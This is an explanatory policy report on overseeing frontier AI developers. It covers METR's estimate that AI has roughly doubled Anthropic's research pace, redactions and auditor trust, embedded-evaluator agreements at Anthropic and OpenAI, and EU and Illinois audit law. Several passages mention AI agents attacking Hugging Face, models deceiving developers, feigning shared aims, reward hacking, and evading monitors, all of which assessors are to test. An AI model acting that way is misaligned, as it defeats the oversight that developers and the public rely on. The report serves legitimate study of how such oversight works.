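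METR's overall conclusion is a judgement based partly on the redacted evidence. Most of the METR staff on the project now think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR acknowledges that the team still disagrees about this. The estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

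METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, and the other causes add to AI's contribution, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's full report divided the acceleration among computing power, data and better algorithms. The public summary rules out faster growth in training compute but doesn't say how much the other two contributed.

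Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them and partly because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

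The two figures can both be right. Suppose staff work takes up 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the other 40%. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/12) ≈ 2.2

The answer depends heavily on the share of time spent waiting, which outsiders don't know.

### Why public models were not enough

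The scores of unreleased models that came after Claude Mythos indicate that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that it had not, and that Mythos was a single jump with the same pace of progress before and after it.

Only models released after April 2026 can show whether progress jumped once or sped up. Suppose again that scores used to rise by 10 points a year, and that a model in April 2026 is 5 points above the old trend. Either a single jump of 5 points or a doubling of the pace in October 2025 would explain this. By October 2026, the best model would still be 5 points above the old trend after a single jump, but 10 points above it if the pace had doubled.

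Anthropic had several models that the public could not use. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR could place an unreleased model on the same timeline as released ones by using the day when most Anthropic employees gained access to it.

Anthropic had already published its own estimates. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz, and its card for Haiku 5.5 raised this to 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Anthropic's estimates were still close to METR's, but readers had to take the company's word for them. Experts outside the company had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

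Other public data could be interpreted in several ways. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. He also finds that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined rate would rise even if neither company sped up, because the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year.

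Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a similar difficulty in interpreting the fourfold productivity gain reported in the system card for Mythos Preview. The gain might be equivalent to having all of Anthropic's technical staff work four times as many hours, but Anthropic did not define productivity clearly enough in the card for outsiders to tell.

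Testing public models is no substitute for this access either. Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest tests of abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Even perfect tests would show only what a model can do. To learn why models are improving faster, METR needed Anthropic's records of computing power, data and staff.

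### What the private Risk Report added

In its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models may pose, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

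The public wording matched the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty, so a reader would have thought that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". After reading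 the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The missing sentence probably would not have helped a competitor, because it describes no method and competitors already knew that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic may have simplified the text for other reasons, but the case shows why an auditor should compare a company's public claims with its private ones, as well as check the claims against the data.

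METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged that the evidence in the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The report also relied substantially on non-public material, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

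### Checking the claim and checking the auditor

METR could test Anthropic's claims against internal data. If Anthropic had attributed the acceleration to more computing power, for example, METR could have looked up how much each training run used. The public does not have this data. It can examine the reasoning METR published and use the chart of index scores, which includes the internal models, to estimate the growth rates another way, but it cannot check whether the scores are right or whether METR gave the redacted evidence the proper weight.

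This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. A reader who knows only the final judgement can't tell how close METR came to a different one.

The reader also can't tell how many independent pieces of evidence METR had. Suppose three findings are each three times as likely if AI has doubled the pace of research as if it has not. If the findings are independent, they favour a doubling by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1. If all three depend on the impressions of the same employees, the ratio may be little better than 3 to 1. Surveys, interviews and a company's internal analyses could easily overlap in this way, and only someone who reads them can check whether they do.

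METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it considers the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration. The two collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably prevented mistakes that outsiders would have made alone. But they work for the company under review, and readers cannot judge how much their explanations of the evidence shaped the result.

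METR kept control of its conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts, so readers would not mistake the public report for all the evidence. But METR could not publish anything Anthropic wanted to remove, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions of this importance.

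### Anthropic's reason for redacting

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said this would worsen the risks that worry METR, because more companies would be accelerating. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

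The history of DeepSeek-R1 supports part of his argument. ByteDance's team could not match DeepSeek's result from the January paper, and two missing numbers may explain much of the difference. A few lines about which training method had become more efficient could save a competitor months of experiments. Some of the material METR saw, such as the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time, could give this kind of hint.

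The argument is weaker for material that describes results without explaining how Anthropic got them. A competitor would learn little about training from the number of employees who answered a survey. Readers can't tell how much of each kind of material Anthropic removed. METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they protect.

Anthropic's two reasons also make its redactions hard to judge from outside. A detail that would help a dangerous competitor would usually help an ordinary one too, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to remove it even if it posed no danger. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, which gave it another interest in what the report revealed. This doesn't show that McCandlish was insincere, but an outsider couldn't confirm that safety required a particular redaction without reading the redacted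 passage.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study. He wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Brinsa objects to the delay as well as the secrecy, because if a model is already helping to build its successor, oversight would be most useful in the months before the public hears of it.

McCandlish and his critics differ mainly over which readers matter most. He is thinking of competitors, who would use the details to speed up, while his critics are thinking of lawmakers and the public, who might use them to decide whether companies should slow down. A published document reaches both groups, so the disagreement would shrink if lawmakers and the public could learn what they need some other way.

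### A second auditor, a summary statistic or a delay

A second auditor could check METR's work without any publication. To test the estimate properly, it would need the underlying data as well as METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it should choose its own method before reading METR's results. Since METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, a second team might well reach a different figure, which would show the public how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis. If both teams reached 1.9 independently, readers would have less reason to worry about METR's judgement.

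But two auditors who receive the same selection of data will miss the same things. The second team should also be able to request material that METR didn't see. Ideally, it would not depend on Anthropic for future invitations, since METR admitted that worries about future invitations had influenced its drafting in the Hugging Face case. A second audit would let another group of people learn Anthropic's secrets and create more work for the same few experts at the company.

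A summary statistic reveals less. Anthropic already publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates AI's part in its research from AL0 (none) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude reached AL4, where it completes most of a task under human oversight, for 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures, but concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

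This number does not measure the speed of research, because Claude could lead many tasks that matter little to the next model. The growth rate of benchmark scores is closer to what the public wants to know. It also seems to reveal little about methods, since Anthropic let METR publish it along with the scores of unreleased models. An auditor could fix the formula in advance, recompute the rate from raw test results every few months, and publish it with the number of tests and the margin of error. Readers would still have to trust the auditor about the raw results, but they would no longer have to wait for a company to invite an auditor. They would also learn little about the causes of this growth, which METR needed the most sensitive data to study.

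Delayed publication would eventually let everyone read the evidence. AI trade secrets lose value as methods change, and if research now moves twice as fast, a six-month delay may protect Anthropic about as well as a year did before. But a delay long enough to protect the company could still be too long for a government that has to decide now. At that speed, Anthropic would make about as much progress during a one-year delay as it used to make in two years.

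A delay would be more useful for holding the auditor to account. METR could publish a hash of the full report now. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When Anthropic later released the report, readers could confirm that it was the original and compare METR's forecast for the next 12 months with what had happened. Anthropic would have to agree to the release date in advance, because otherwise it might keep postponing a report that embarrassed it.

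## The access agreements of Anthropic and OpenAI, measured against evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with ongoing access can follow up a worrying sign without negotiating a new study each time. Anthropic's terms, published in October, give one evaluator roughly the access it promised. OpenAI's terms, published in November, let four evaluators see much less than an employee would.

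### From promise to contract

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay that the company would give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

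Both companies also promised freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of them said the precautions under discussion were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

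By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. In June, however, METR had needed OpenAI's approval for its entire post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

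### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It says they need expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The expertise includes knowing how a test can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

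CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator access. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts of their reports. The third adds employee-level access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

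METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says its partnerships with organizations other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

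The first tier doesn't meet Anthropic's fourth requirement, since SecureBio cannot publish freely. Anthropic argues that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a relationship with the company. That is a fair reason for Anthropic to comment on a draft and correct mistakes, but a weaker one for a right of approval, which would also let the company withhold a report with no mistakes.

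Anthropic gives six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the rule that employees may share information with METR in conversation as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

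Each exception has an ordinary justification but leaves a gap. Customers expect privacy, but if a model does damage while working for a customer, the best record of it may be in that customer's data. Privilege lets a company speak frankly to its lawyers, but it could also cover a memo about whether a model had crossed a safety threshold. The architecture would interest rivals and matters little for most questions about behaviour, but withholding it probably means METR can't inspect the raw weights either, because their arrangement shows the number and width of the network's layers.

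Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's separate November assessment, which suggests that the categories may still cover a great deal when the question concerns training methods.

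### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. It presents the agreements partly as a way to meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI gives each assessor only what OpenAI thinks the task requires, so the terms differ considerably between assessors.

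Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: training did not reward models for working against their developers; strong tests do not bring out such behaviour; models have not attempted it during internal use; and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining questions.

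Apollo is limited more by scope than by time. Its six researchers will have 24 person-months if they all work full time, while the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. But Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, for particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites Apollo's announcement.

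Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI can hide unfavourable results. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. UA.News adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can therefore publish a damaging conclusion, but may have to leave out the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

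Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They may use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety-case documents, and may run some of their own tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

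Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. This is a serious restriction, because nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a fault in a similar model, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee.

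OpenAI intends to have METR carry out two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run, sample from its checkpoints, and read the monitoring records and the models' attempts at their tasks. This could help explain how training produces bad behaviour, a question the Hugging Face investigators had to leave out. The second would test OpenAI's monitors again after an earlier joint exercise, but OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on it.

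Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to help the public judge whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

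### What an employee tells an assessor

Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for three days because it raised too many false alarms. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it finds there. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

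The rule protects OpenAI from an employee who misremembers or speaks loosely. It also helps readers, because a formal statement commits the company in a way a casual remark does not. But an auditor most needs to hear about things nobody wrote down, and those are the hardest to establish independently. For example, an engineer may know that her team considered stopping a training run and decided against it, though no document mentions the discussion. Asking OpenAI to attest to this might also reveal who told Apollo.

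OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a colleague's decision therefore cannot raise it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved her.

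Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because staff can point out what evaluators have overlooked. Evaluators can similarly learn from internal messages about staff disagreements they would not have known to ask about.

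Employees may also fear for their jobs. Koch (2026), an advocate who helps AI whistleblowers, argued on 12 October in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Even if the dismissals were not retaliation, employees who suspect they were may be less willing to talk to an auditor. The auditor can reduce this fear by interviewing employees privately and not disclosing their names, but the attestation rule makes that difficult.

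### What the evaluators asked for

METR published its own conditions in mid-October. CNA reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes a further condition from METR's proposal for assessing alignment, that independent experimenters should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar problems, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

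The table compares the three agreements with the best-documented terms against these conditions and the September promises.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing access | Promised in September | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access like an employee's | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three exceptions | Only for agreed claims, models and periods | No, by Transluce's own account |
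| Code and infrastructure | Internal tools, but no details of architecture | Relevant code and datasets | Selected tests, transcripts and documents |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to others | No interviews mentioned |
| Publication without approval | Yes, after redactions in narrow categories | Yes, after redactions of confidential material | Yes, after redactions, but nothing about internal-only models |
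| Openness about limits | May say whether redactions were justified | May explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations | Will publish its access requests and OpenAI's answers |

The agreements come closest to meeting METR's conditions on openness about limits, since all three evaluators may tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters. The agreements differ most on access to staff, with METR able to speak to Anthropic's employees almost as freely as a colleague can.

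METR's agreement with OpenAI also falls short of METR's own alignment proposal. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the work will be "less expansive" than proposed. The proposal was meant to establish the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do. A study of one training run cannot establish that, because a model may also behave badly in another run or only after staff start using it for real work.

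Timely publication may conflict with another of OpenAI's rules. The company's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and the November agreements provide for disclosure periods. A delay makes sense if attackers could exploit the flaw, as with a jailbreak that reveals how to make a toxin. It is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's tests miss deception in its models, since outsiders could do little harm with that knowledge and customers may already be using the models.

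OpenAI's terms include a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Charnock and colleagues suggested similar protections for companies that give evaluators access much like an employee's. OpenAI has adopted many of these protections but does not grant access that broad.

On the scale in *Expanding External Access*, Apollo and Transluce will have at least grey-box access, since both can query models and read their reasoning. Goodfire analyses the models' internal activity, which requires something close to white-box access. Goodfire is therefore the assessor with the deepest access to OpenAI's models, and it reports mainly to OpenAI.

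The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues indicate how far a reader can rely on the results. The first three are limited, moderate and high assurance, and the fourth and highest requires continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the scale comes from AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI.

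Transluce's six weeks correspond to limited assurance, although the transcripts and safety-case documents go beyond what that level needs. Apollo will see some training data, a kind of access that belongs to high assurance, but only where the data bears on the four claims. Apollo might reach moderate assurance on those claims, but it cannot do so for OpenAI as a whole because it won't examine how the company makes most of its safety decisions.

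METR could reach moderate assurance at Anthropic if six people can cover enough of the company's work. It cannot reach high assurance without seeing the architecture, since Brundage and colleagues count that as part of white-box access. Moderate assurance assumes the company is honest, and Apollo has to rely on that assumption more than METR does because OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo talks to and can withhold some of the data.

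### OpenAI's reply to its critics

Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the four agreements do not keep Altman's promise. He still welcomes them, since OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he considers the assessors credible. He hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman described, but worries that OpenAI is retreating, because its announcement mentions the White House Accord but not the September pledge.

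OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can obtain formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

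This reply has some merit. A company that has just had several security incidents has reason to begin with a small group and limited permissions. Transluce already plans a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI also chose four organisations with different skills, whereas Anthropic has given deep access only to METR. A team that studies a single training run closely may find faults that a team responsible for a whole company would miss.

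The lack of a common standard is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI could have measured its agreements against several existing ones and explained where it had chosen to offer less. Altman himself had promised access like an employee's, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could grant something close to it. METR's proposal was also public, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

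### Payment, other business and the next invitation

An evaluator that depends on a company could write a lenient report even with full access to its files. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies the devices and workspace, and must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a company could misuse such screening to exclude its most persistent critics.

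Other business between an evaluator and its client can matter as much as a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a firm has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might make another offer. Readers of Goodfire's reports should know about this, even if its research is sound.

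Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too small and too close to the industry, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

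Anthropic's October terms address part of this criticism, because METR can now publish over the company's objections, but they don't remove the social ties. An evaluator from another field would have fewer ties but might not know which training records to ask for.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication once it has finished its current review, and Transluce is still negotiating the details of its larger assessment. Each evaluator has something to gain from satisfying the company it evaluates, though both may be entirely honest. METR admitted to feeling this kind of pressure in the Hugging Face case.

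The ban on working at two companies at once, which Reuters reported was under discussion, could make evaluators more dependent on a single company. It would lower the risk that secrets reach a rival, but an evaluator that works with only one company would lose all its access if that company ended the arrangement. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it risks less by offending one of them. It could protect each company's secrets by assigning different staff to each, as accounting firms do when they audit competitors.

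## European, state and federal law: what developers must show to auditors and regulators

Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI see only what their agreements with the companies allow, and both companies signed voluntarily. A law can give an outsider the right to examine a model even if the developer objects. The European Union's regulator has had this right since August 2026. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California requires developers to report some incidents but does not require them to give an auditor access.

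### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission, through its AI Office, in charge of overseeing general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider (the Act's word for a developer) for the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The documentation must describe the training data, including where they came from and how the provider filtered them.

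Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate the model itself when the documents were not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The article mentions access through interfaces and to source code but gives few details.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what access the Commission may request. This includes the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Amodei and Altman promised evaluators similar access in September, but the Commission can order providers to give it.

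The regulation also lets the Commission set a minimum connection speed, so that a slow interface doesn't weaken a test by limiting the number of queries. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's requests, which would keep the test questions out of the provider's training data.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months, so METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI would count against it but not automatically disqualify it. The provider can object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

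Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

Under Recital 167 of the Act, everyone who applies the law should protect trade secrets, and the experts must keep what they see confidential. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version of the document and describe what each redaction covers. If the company fails to do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can even disclose a genuine business secret if there is an overriding interest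 in doing so. The Commission therefore has the final say on disclosure in these proceedings, whereas Anthropic had the final say on what METR could publish in its November assessment.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about their practices, and may use its formal powers when these are not enough. No formal demand for access to a model seems to have become public yet, so it is unclear how much the Commission will ask for in practice.

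The Act does not apply until 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to answers published by the European Commission (2025). These models include OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

### What the Code of Practice offers evaluators

The EU AI Act does not require companies to hire outside evaluators. The Code of Practice asks for them, but signing it is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the Code's safety chapter to show that it meets its duties under the Act, as the Commission explains in *GPAI code of practice*. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

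The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's terms. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and must give them adequate access. This can include access to the chain of thought, internal activity, the raw scores behind word probabilities, and the model version with the fewest safety measures. The Code also calls for adequate time, staff and computing power.

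A signatory may do without outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find suitable evaluators and found none. It can also limit what evaluators receive, because the Code calls only for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access* proposes a level of access for each of these three standards.

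| Standard in the Code | Proposed access to the model | Proposed information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| State of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| More innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

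These levels don't bind the Commission, but the Code gives some support for the middle one. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the proposed levels are right, a company that offers only black-box access to a much more capable model should have to explain why.

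Evaluators often get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that SecureBio received four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI may still have complied with the Code, since other evaluators may have had longer. But SecureBio could not have used the Code to demand more time, because only the Commission can enforce the duties behind it.

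### What Illinois auditors will see

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

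The audit duty applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took five times the computing threshold. Pretraining DeepSeek's V3-Base took about a thirtieth of the threshold.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The section also requires a report with each new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer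 that sets lax limits and keeps to them could pass.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

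The Act protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger or violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list the auditor, so an engineer who wants to report a skipped test may be safer telling the attorney general than the auditor.

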